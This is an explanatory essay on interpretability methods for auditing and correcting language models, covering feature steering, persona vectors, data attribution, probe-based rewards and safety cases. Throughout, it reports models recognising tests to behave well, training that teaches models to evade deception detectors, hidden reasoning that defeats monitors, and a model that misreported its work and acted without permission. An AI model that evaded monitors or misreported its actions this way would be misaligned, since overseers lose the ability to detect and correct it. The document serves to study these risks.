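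Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, keeps the estimate at "low". The model had the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. These scores are hard to interpret on their own, because a model's ability to recognise tests matters most in simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also says the company broadened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Broadening the tests addresses test awareness more directly than suppressing it does, if the new scenarios are realistic enough that the model does not recognise them as tests.

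### Who checks the results

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, selected the features, set the strength of the interventions and decided what to publish. The company has often published results that reflect badly on its own tests, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments without access to the Claude models' activations. AuditBench is easier to check because its models, agent and training data are public, although several of its authors work at Anthropic.

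Outside organisations have mostly tested behaviour. Apollo Research tested Sonnet 4.5 and could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). This supports Anthropic's concern but does not confirm its explanation of what happens inside the model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, compared with earlier models, Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to. Anthropic reconciles this with its own results by suggesting that the ability was already there and that training made the model apply it more readily.

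The outside evaluation of Opus 5.5 by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, addressed a different question, whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research. METR had ten business days of access through Anthropic's interface and used five tasks to judge this. METR states in its summary that the evaluation doesn't assess alignment. It worked without payment and approved the final text, but Anthropic had been able to review and edit it. The evaluation is therefore an outside check on one risk and doesn't test Anthropic's account of the model's internal states.

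According to allthings.how, Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos Preview, review a nearly final draft of the alignment section for Opus 4.7. Its feedback was that the company had put the assessment together under time pressure and that questions about test awareness remained open. The criticism was useful, but a model from the same developer could easily share the blind spots of the model it is reviewing.

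OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published research that could support such audits. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used SAEs to find features linked to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind has released dictionaries for its open models and uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini. None of this work is an audit of a particular commercial model before release, so it can't be compared directly with the findings in Anthropic's system cards.

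Companies also differ in what they disclose, which makes comparison even harder. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi contrasts Anthropic's 150-page report on that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, which often mentions a test without giving the result. He complains that Anthropic's report also leaves out the results of several tests. A short report is weak evidence that a company did little testing, but it gives outsiders almost no way to judge how good the testing was.

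## Changing a model through its representations

Developers who find a problem in a model before release usually fix it by rewriting the model's instructions or training it further on examples of good behaviour. With access to the model's internals, they can also steer the model while it runs, use its representations to find the training data behind the problem, or base training rewards on its internal signals. These methods take extra work, so they are worth using only if they do better than the usual fixes.

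### What steering gains and what it damages

*Golden Gate Claude* showed that steering can change a model's behaviour, but not whether it is precise enough to be useful. *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus, Tamkin et al., Anthropic, 2024) tested this with 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. The researchers added each feature's direction to the model's activations, multiplied by a factor from −20 to 20, and then gave the steered model multiple-choice tests of bias, political opinion and general knowledge.

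For all 29 features, steering factors between −5 and 5 did relatively little harm to the model's scores on the knowledge tests. Steering within this range could still change the model's answers a great deal, though not always on the intended topic. Outside this range, accuracy fell sharply, and some settings made the model unusable.

| Feature | Effect on a related test | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
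| Multiple perspectives and balance | Overall bias score fell by about 3%, and age bias by 17% | Accuracy on the bias test held steady |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers rose by 50% | Anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6% |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score rose by 10% | Age bias score rose by 13% |

The last row shows the risk of choosing a feature by its label. A developer who strengthened "gender bias awareness" to make Claude fairer would get a worse score, because the label describes what activates the feature rather than its effects. Side effects were just as hard to predict. The anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than a feature for immigration did (3.9%).

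Small differences in these results are unreliable, because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. They also steered the model while it read the question, which may have changed how it understood the question. In a limited comparison, prompting had about the same balance of intended and unintended effects as steering. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for steering with refusal features, which also made the model refuse harmless requests more often and lowered its benchmark scores.

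### AxBench and a partial rebuttal

In 2025 Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering with its alternatives. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, while the method under test tries to make it include a concept, such as baseball. A language model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (*c*), follows the instruction (*i*) and is fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

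$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the whole score is 0, so an answer that is full of baseball but ignores the request for a poem scores nothing. The score therefore measures both the intended effect and the damage to the rest of the answer.

SAE features did worse than simple baselines, and prompting did much better than the other methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think the features had poor labels. They took labels from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, instead of asking a language model for them. They checked how well the activity of every feature in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary matched each tag, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used the same strength for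 all of them.

With these changes, features from several forums still scored below prompting but about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The comparison may understate LoRA's performance, because Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from the original benchmark. Prompting improved on the new labels, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to work with than the original labels, and LoRA might have improved too.

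On the concept rating alone, Jørgensen and Hansen found that steering came close to prompting, even when they dropped the step that selected features for their effect on the output. So a good label based on when a feature is active can predict what the feature does. They nevertheless call steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for research than in products.

### Steering along a curve

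Some of the damage may come from steering in straight lines. On the circle of weekdays described earlier, with a radius of 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within about 0.22 of the centre. At that point, the part of the activation in the plane of the circle is much shorter than it is for any real day. Moving around the circle instead keeps that part's length at 1 and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

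Goodfire tested this kind of steering, which it calls manifold steering, in May 2026. According to a summary in slides hosted by the Japanese research institute IPMU (2026), steering along the curve moved the model's probabilities steadily from each value to its neighbour. Straight-line steering made them jump between values that aren't next to each other. In Goodfire's demonstration with a car on a hill, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up and down.

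These are good results for quantities with a known order. For honesty or caution, researchers would first have to find out whether the model represents either one along a curve, and what shape that curve has. A smooth path from Monday to Thursday also doesn't show that steering works better than prompting, since a user who wants the answer "Thursday" can ask for it.

### Finding the persona behind bad behaviour

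Representations may be more useful for working out why a model misbehaves. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task to behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when GPT-4o, which they had trained to write insecure code, began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

To find the cause, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used SAEs to compare OpenAI models' activations before and after fine-tuning. They found several features for "misaligned personas", which are characters a model can adopt. A feature for a toxic persona controlled the bad behaviour most strongly, and they could use it to predict whether a model would become misaligned. Further fine-tuning on just a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

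The repair used ordinary fine-tuning and didn't require the feature. But the feature may explain why so few examples were enough. If a single persona causes bad answers on many topics, correcting it on some topics could correct it on the rest.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to four models with public weights. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering with single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. It also brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misaligned answers.

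The researchers searched a million web documents from a public pretraining collection for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the personas come from ordinary human writing. A stronger test would remove such stories from the pretraining data, retrain the model and check whether harmful fine-tuning still has the same effect.

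### Persona vectors

Researchers can also find a direction for a trait without a dictionary. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the method. It starts from a description of a trait in plain language, from which an automated process produces contrasting examples. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

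$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Developers can monitor how far activations extend along **v**, or subtract a multiple of **v** from them to suppress the trait. Chen and colleagues found that the shift in activations along **v** during fine-tuning predicted how strongly the model would show the trait afterwards.

They also used the vector to prevent the change, by steering the model *towards* the unwanted trait during training. A simple example shows why this can work. Suppose the training examples are flattering, and a model needs a value of 4 along the flattery direction to reproduce them. Normally, training changes the weights until they produce the 4. If the researchers add the 4 themselves, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it. When they stop adding it after training, the flattery disappears.

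In real training, the vector may also contain things that developers want the model to learn. But this method has an advantage over subtracting the vector after release, because developers don't have to alter the finished model's activations.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Preventive steering requires developers to know which trait to prevent. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to identify it before training. The researchers studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Their main dataset was Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 pairs from the non-profit institute Ai2.

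The researchers ran both answers in each pair through Llama 3.1 8B and an SAE, and grouped features that tend to be active together. They looked for groups that were more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones. The method predicts that training will strengthen whatever these groups represent. Applying it to one kind of prompt at a time helps separate refusals of dangerous requests from refusals of harmless ones.

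The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed after training (*R*² = 0.9). For changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%. Many of those kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, so the method is weaker on the rare behaviours that ordinary tests are also likely to miss.

The 90% figure calls for some caution because the researchers measured both the prediction and the outcome with SAE features, so both would miss any change that the dictionary doesn't represent. They also took the prompts for this comparison from Dolci. A separate refusal test gives more independent support, since training on Dolci made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, as predicted.

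Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* traces part of this to pairs in which a fictional setting disguises a harmful request and the preferred answer goes along with it. Goodfire reports that correcting for such examples kept the general gains from training without weakening the safeguards. Other problems were harder to fix:

- The model learned to add links when asked for resources on sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented. The interventions only partly reduced this.
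- It began to praise users who sent it nonsensical theories of physics. Overall flattery hardly changed, so a general test missed the problem. The interventions didn't fully remove it either.
- It became eager to write a very specific kind of fan fiction, in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

Nobody would have written a test for the fish stories, so finding them is good evidence that the method can reveal unexpected lessons in a dataset. Ai2 (2026) explained in its own account, published in September, that Goodfire could trace the safety problem to individual examples because Ai2 releases its data and intermediate models. But Ai2 relayed Goodfire's experiments without repeating them, and Goodfire is building the method into a product.

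In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for biases that proposed training data might cause, without training the model on it. They average the model's representations of the data and add the average to its activations. This takes little compute, but rare examples would barely affect the average.

*Concept Influence* traces a model's trait back to the training examples that produced it. In one test, a standard method that traces an answer to training data returned concepts the question happened to mention, including tax relief and cooking. Tracing the "evil" trait instead returned conspiracy theories and criminality, mostly from the harmful part of the training data.

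### Blocking an unwanted lesson

If developers find that a model would learn an unwanted trait from a dataset, they can remove the examples that teach it, steer the model during training, or change the reward. They can also use inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the trait. The model can then learn to associate the trait with that prompt, which developers leave out after training.

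Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues tested these methods by planting traits in the training data. They altered the answers to 5% of the prompts so that, for example, the model brought up goblins in about half of its replies on unrelated topics. All four methods could reduce planted traits. Removing individual tokens worked well against formatting habits such as emoji and tables, but less well against diffuse traits such as overconfidence, because these don't depend on particular words.

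Developers can also filter much earlier, in the pretraining data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pretraining data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering individual tokens removed as much of the unwanted ability as filtering whole documents, with less harm to other abilities, and filtering became more effective in larger models. Pretraining filtering only works on problems that developers can recognise in advance, and it requires training the model from the start.

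### Rewarding internal signals

The most direct use of internal signals is to make them part of the reward. In the idealised account that Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues use, training changes the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* according to

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here *r* is the reward, and β controls how closely the model has to stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose that a plain answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, β is 1, and the rewards are 1 and 2. After training, the model gives the flattering answer about 73% of the time. If a probe or feature measures flattery with a score *s*, developers can replace the reward with

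$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y).$$

If the flattering answer scores 1, the plain one scores 0 and λ is 1, the two answers become equally likely again. On formatting habits, this method was among the most consistent and mostly preserved general accuracy, but its results depended heavily on which detector supplied the score.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used internal signals to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. The rewards came from probes, not from a feature dictionary as the title might suggest. Two probes find factual claims as the model writes and estimate whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the model has to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score retractions and corrections, and training uses the scores as rewards. The researchers trained all four probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web.

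The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, and much of that benefit came from checking the model as it wrote. For every 100 false claims by the original model, training alone prevented only about 10. Inserting corrections into the text prevented another 35 by affecting what the model wrote next, and correcting or retracting claims resolved the other 13. With the same monitor and inserted corrections but no new training, the original model made roughly 31% fewer false claims.

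The training hardly reduced general ability. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and none of the other nine benchmarks changed by more than one point. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it hadn't simply learned to say less. But the monitor caught only 56% of false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of those.

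### Whether the model learns to satisfy the detector

Training a model against a detector of bad behaviour can remove the behaviour, or it can change the model so that the detector misses the behaviour. In the second case, the behaviour remains and developers have lost a tool for finding it. Many safety researchers therefore prefer to use detectors for monitoring and not in training.

One safeguard is to use some detectors in training and hold others back for checking. Prasad and colleagues also computed the reward from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so that the trained model couldn't raise its score by changing its own activations. After training, the reward probes worked about equally well for judging corrections when applied to the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. The researchers conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading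 the probes in this case, but acknowledge that more training might change this.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that training against a deception detector in a realistic coding task could produce either honesty or evasion, and that a strong enough penalty and a tight enough limit on how far the model could change could together yield honest models. Goodfire warns that if a method removes a concept's direction during training but the data still require the concept, the model will eventually learn another way to express it. This is a reason to correct the data as well as the reward.

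Holding a detector back from training helps only while it stays independent of how the model is trained and selected. A second probe trained on the same examples as the first may miss the same cases. Developers can also make a good detector less reliable by using it to choose between models. Suppose it catches 90% of evasive models, and a developer keeps training new models until one passes. If the first 20 are all evasive and the detector's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The developer would then have selected an evasive model without training against the detector.

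### A fair test against ordinary fine-tuning

To show that internal signals are worth using in training, researchers need to compare them with ordinary fine-tuning at the same total cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. This is a large saving, but it doesn't show how well ordinary training would have done for $3,800. The comparison should also include the cost of labels for training the probes and of training any SAE the method uses. Ordinary fine-tuning is already hard to beat for emergent misalignment, since a few hundred ordinary examples were enough to reverse it.

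Both models should then be tested in situations unlike those in training, with a grader that did not help produce the labels. Prasad and colleagues tested mainly on long factual answers, the same kind of task they had trained on, and used Gemini both to label the training data and to grade the results. They checked many of the labels by hand, which helps. A test on another kind of task would show whether the model had become more careful about facts in general.

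A Goodfire study of probe-based data attribution comes closer to this design. It concerns a harmful behaviour that arose naturally when Ai2 trained its OLMo 2 models. The researchers used several methods to rank the training pairs, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and repeated the training. They then compared each new model with one trained on the unchanged data, using 120 prompts kept out of training. That is enough prompts to detect a large improvement, but a fall in harmful replies from 20% to 15% would mean only six fewer, which could easily be chance.

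## What would justify calling a model safe

Monitoring a model, auditing it and correcting its training can all reduce risk, but a developer must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies justify such decisions with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a model that is safe enough to answer customers' questions may not be safe enough to run code unsupervised.

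A feature map could help developers find problems to fix. A more ambitious use would be to show that a model does not have a particular problem.

### An argument from an inactive feature

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model has no disposition to sabotage safety research. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way when the circumstances are right, so a model can have one without ever having acted on it. With a feature dictionary, the developer could argue as follows:

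1. If the model sabotaged research, its activations would represent what it was doing.
2. The dictionary contains a feature for that representation.
3. Researchers have described the feature correctly, so they know which one to watch.
4. The feature is active whenever the model acts on the disposition, in deployment as well as in tests.
5. The feature was not active during the tests.
6. Therefore, the model has no disposition to sabotage research.

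Even if all five premises are true, they show only that the model didn't sabotage anything during the tests. To reach the conclusion, the developer also has to assume that the tests included a situation in which a model disposed to sabotage would have attempted it. An alarm that keeps running after release doesn't need this assumption, as long as it goes off at the first real attempt and someone can stop the model in time.

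### Where the premises are weak

A model that lies about its work probably represents the lie, because it has to keep its story consistent while also representing the truth. But a reckless model, rewarded in training for finishing tasks regardless of the consequences, may exceed its permissions out of habit, with nothing in its activations that represents breaking a rule.

The model may also represent the situation in terms that people wouldn't think of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, gives the example of image models that learned to identify fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. A language model could similarly learn to misbehave whenever a prompt lacks some phrase that is common in tests. Researchers looking for a feature for "nobody is watching" wouldn't find one, although the model would behave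 as if it had one.

Even if a model represents a concept, the dictionary may have no feature for it. Anthropic's largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London boroughs, and rarer concepts were less likely to have one. Researchers may also mislabel a feature, since a label can score well on the usual tests even if the feature doesn't activate in most of the cases the label covers.

The weakest claim is probably that the feature is active *whenever* the model acts on the disposition. Absorption can leave gaps in a general feature where a more specific one activates instead, and the "living room" feature that worked almost perfectly in English largely failed in French. A developer can look for gaps only in the kinds of text that someone has thought to try.

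Checking that the feature was inactive is easier, because the researchers can read its strength directly. But they have to choose a threshold, since many features are weakly active on unrelated text. If the threshold is high, a feature counted as inactive may still be somewhat active.

Finally, the tests may not have given the model a real occasion to misbehave. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done in Anthropic's honeypots, even a sabotage feature that works perfectly should be inactive. Tests can also omit the relevant situation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed and that appeared when staff used a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations based on those failures.

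### How modest doubts combine

Even if the measurement is certain, the argument still depends on five doubtful claims: that the representation exists, that the dictionary contains a feature for it, that the feature's description is right, that the feature is active whenever it should be, and that the tests included a real occasion for it to be active. If these claims are independent, the probability that all of them hold is the product of their probabilities.

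To see what an inactive feature is worth, suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the disposition. Suppose also that the feature is never active in a model without the disposition, and that it misses the disposition if any of the five claims is false. If *q* is the probability that all five hold, then

$$P(\text{disposition} \mid \text{feature inactive}) = \frac{0.1\,(1-q)}{0.1\,(1-q) + 0.9}.$$

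| Confidence in each claim | Chance that all five hold | Remaining chance of the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 59% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 77% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 0.5% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much confidence the argument requires. A developer who is 90% sure of each of the five claims has reduced the risk by slightly more than half, which is useful but far from enough to call the model safe. Reducing the risk to a twentieth takes 99% confidence in each claim, and no study so far justifies that much confidence in even one of them for a disposition such as sabotage.

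But the claims are unlikely to be independent. With 90% confidence in each, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 50%, if no two fail together, to 90%, if they always fail together. So dependence could make the argument stronger than the table shows.

The argument is probably weaker where it matters most, for rare concepts, because rarity threatens several claims at once. A rare concept is less likely to have a feature, harder to describe correctly and less likely to come up in a test. Suppose each claim holds for 98% of common concepts but only 50% of rare ones, and one concept in six is rare. Each claim still holds for 90% of concepts overall. But for a rare concept, the chance that all five claims hold is only about 3%, so an inactive feature lowers the risk only from 10% to 9.7%. A developer who had measured the 90% on a mixture of concepts would think the risk had more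 than halved.

A better approach is to measure how well the whole procedure finds planted dispositions, as in AuditBench. Researchers then don't have to assume that the claims are independent, though natural dispositions may still be harder to find than planted ones.

### Why finding a problem takes less

A developer who finds one serious problem can conclude that a model is unsafe without knowing whether the dictionary is complete. Suppose a model has ten hidden problems, and an audit independently has a 30% chance of finding each. The audit will find at least one 97% of the time, but it will find all ten only about six times in a million. It can therefore reliably show that this model has problems, even though it is too weak to show that a model has none.

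Mistakes also matter less in a search for problems, because researchers can check what they find. If a feature for deception is active, they can read the transcript, vary the prompt and see whether the model misleads anyone. This check is necessary because a feature for lying can also be active when the model is only reading about lies. A false lead wastes some of their time, but a search that finds nothing leaves them nothing to check, so a missed problem may go unnoticed until the model is in use.

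In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, this was because the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and because it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI could act on these findings from behavioural tests without a list of everything else that might be wrong with the model. Passing the same tests would have been much weaker evidence that the model was safe.

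### Adding a layer of evidence

Internal evidence can also be just one part of a safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. During training, when OpenAI is less certain that a model is aligned, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what the model can access.

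An additional check helps less if it misses the same dangerous models as the others. Suppose three checks each miss half of all dangerous models. If their failures are independent, all three miss 12.5% of these models. Now suppose a quarter of dangerous models recognise every test and behave well during it, so all three checks miss them, and each check independently misses a third of the rest. Each check still misses half of all dangerous models, but all three now miss about 28% of them.

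Internal methods are most valuable if they catch problems that behavioural tests miss. They may detect when a model represents that it is being tested without mentioning it, as several Claude models did. They are less likely to detect a disposition that never becomes active during the test.

### A test set for safety

One hope is that interpretability could become a "test set for safety". A test set is data that developers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned something general or only memorised its examples. Similarly, a model that behaves well in safety training may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned to behave honestly only in situations like those in training. Researchers might be able to tell which by examining the reasons for the model's behaviour.

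Internal measurements would have to meet two conditions to serve as a test set for safety. Developers would have to keep at least some of them out of training, because a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. The measurements would also have to work in situations unlike those in which researchers developed them. An ordinary test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so even a perfect score guarantees little about performance on different data, which is what a safety test set would need to cover.

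Some encouraging evidence suggests that features can generalise this far. Besides the features that respond to images, Templeton and colleagues found others that respond both to an instance of something and to discussion of it, such as code with a security hole and a general text about security holes. The features for harmful intent and living rooms generalised less well.

A safety case that relies on features holds for new inputs only if the dictionary still reconstructs the model's activations, the features keep their meaning, and the model keeps using the same mechanism. Developers can check the reconstruction while the model is in use, without labels, by measuring the error on each token. If the error is unusually high, they should treat an inactive feature as inconclusive. A low error doesn't show that the features have kept their meaning or that the mechanism is the same, so developers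 need to test both with experiments on new kinds of input.

### How much understanding to aim for

Whether these demands are realistic depends partly on how much of a network people can ever understand. In their review, Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Showing that a model is safe in every situation would require predicting its behaviour on arbitrary inputs, while many useful applications would require only achieving a practical goal. The review's authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and many other groups, though it doesn't necessarily represent each author's views. It concludes that the field still has "considerable distance to cover" before it achieves most of its goals.

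Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a more specific target in April 2025, writing that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Meeting this ambitious goal would not certify that a model has no problems. A method that independently found each of ten problems 80% of the time would arguably meet the goal, yet would find all ten only 11% of the time.

Anthropic has made progress towards this goal, particularly in detecting when Claude recognises a test. But its auditors usually failed to find the model's hidden motive in an auditing game, even with Natural Language Autoencoders, so its methods are still far from reliable. Besides its interpretability work, the company had pledged by September 2026 to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as its employees, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

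In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that their team had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They choose a concrete safety problem, measure progress on a task with a checkable answer, and try simple methods before complicated ones. In their earlier results, linear probes beat SAE features at detecting harmful intent, which is a good reason to try simple methods first. The risk is that methods that work on problems researchers can already measure will fail on problems they can't. Nanda's reply to Cammarata's essay shows that he hasn't since become more optimistic about guarantees.

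Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is more sceptical of the whole project. In May 2025 he and Laura Hiscott argued that researchers shouldn't expect to reduce a system as complex as a neural network to mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow, and that years of work had produced little of practical use. They preferred to study a model's representations from the top down, starting with high-level properties such as honesty. They object to explaining a model piece by piece but not to looking inside it, so the success of probes supports their position. Their argument is strongest against a complete account of a network, since any explanation short enough to read must leave out nearly everything, and weaker against a partial account of one decision, such as the tracing of Claude's answer about Dallas and Texas.

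Hyperdimensional describes an optimistic scenario in which a near-perfect "brain scan" runs throughout deployment and reveals whenever a model is deceiving someone. The essay says the field is very far from this, and quotes Chris Olah, a founder of the field who works at Anthropic, warning that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If Olah is right, a complete certificate is impossible, but Nanda's approach would lose little because it does not depend on seeing everything.

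### What developers asked of safety cases in 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

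The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the measures:

- Developers should clean the training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in their training environments.
- They should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress.
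- Automated graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there.
- A live monitor with high recall should detect misaligned actions, and a priority alert should be able to pause the run automatically.

Most feature detectors lack sensitivity, also called recall. Internal evidence would be particularly useful for tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, because a model could otherwise fall below a threshold just by mentioning tests less often.

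By November, OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had already introduced. It also agreed to let four outside organisations assess its work, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training, which is closer to looking for problems than to certifying that a model is safe. According to thezvi, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

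Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, has the assignment closest to the argument from an inactive feature. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether evaluations can provoke subversion, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the reasoning is undetectable, finding no subversion during internal use would be much less reassuring.

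These assessments are more independent than anything OpenAI could write about itself, but thezvi points out that they are short pilots with far less access than an employee has, and that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo may publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind those conclusions.

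### When written reasoning reveals less

Developers currently get much of their evidence about a model's intentions from its written reasoning. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

The less a model such as GPT-6 Astra reveals in its written reasoning, the more an internal monitor can add. Suppose a model attempts sabotage 1,000 times. One monitor catches every attempt that appears in the written reasoning, and an internal probe independently catches half of all attempts. The probe catches 50 additional attempts if 900 appear in the reasoning, and 300 if only 400 do.

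However, less revealing reasoning could also make probes harder to build. Researchers often rely on what a model writes to label examples of deception or check what an internal signal means. If models stop writing down their intentions, researchers will have fewer confirmed cases for training and testing probes. This is a reason to develop internal monitors while written reasoning is still informative enough to check them against.

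OpenAI already uses internal signals for this purpose. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent and further automated investigation. People respond to what these find. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

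### Whether anyone requires internal evidence

Developers can use evidence from a model's activations without requiring it, and probably no developer's framework yet makes such evidence a condition for training or releasing a model. The Indian Express' account of OpenAI's guidelines doesn't mention such a condition, although a news summary could easily leave one out. Anthropic has published white-box findings in its system cards since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it released Claude Opus 4.7 without fully resolving a worrying one.

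Requiring a clean internal result before each release might also be premature, because it would give developers a reason to use whichever dictionary, threshold and set of tests produced one. A better rule would require developers to report which internal methods they used, how often those methods find planted problems, and what they did about anything they found. This would encourage developers to use the methods to find problems, which sometimes works, without treating a clean result as proof of safety.
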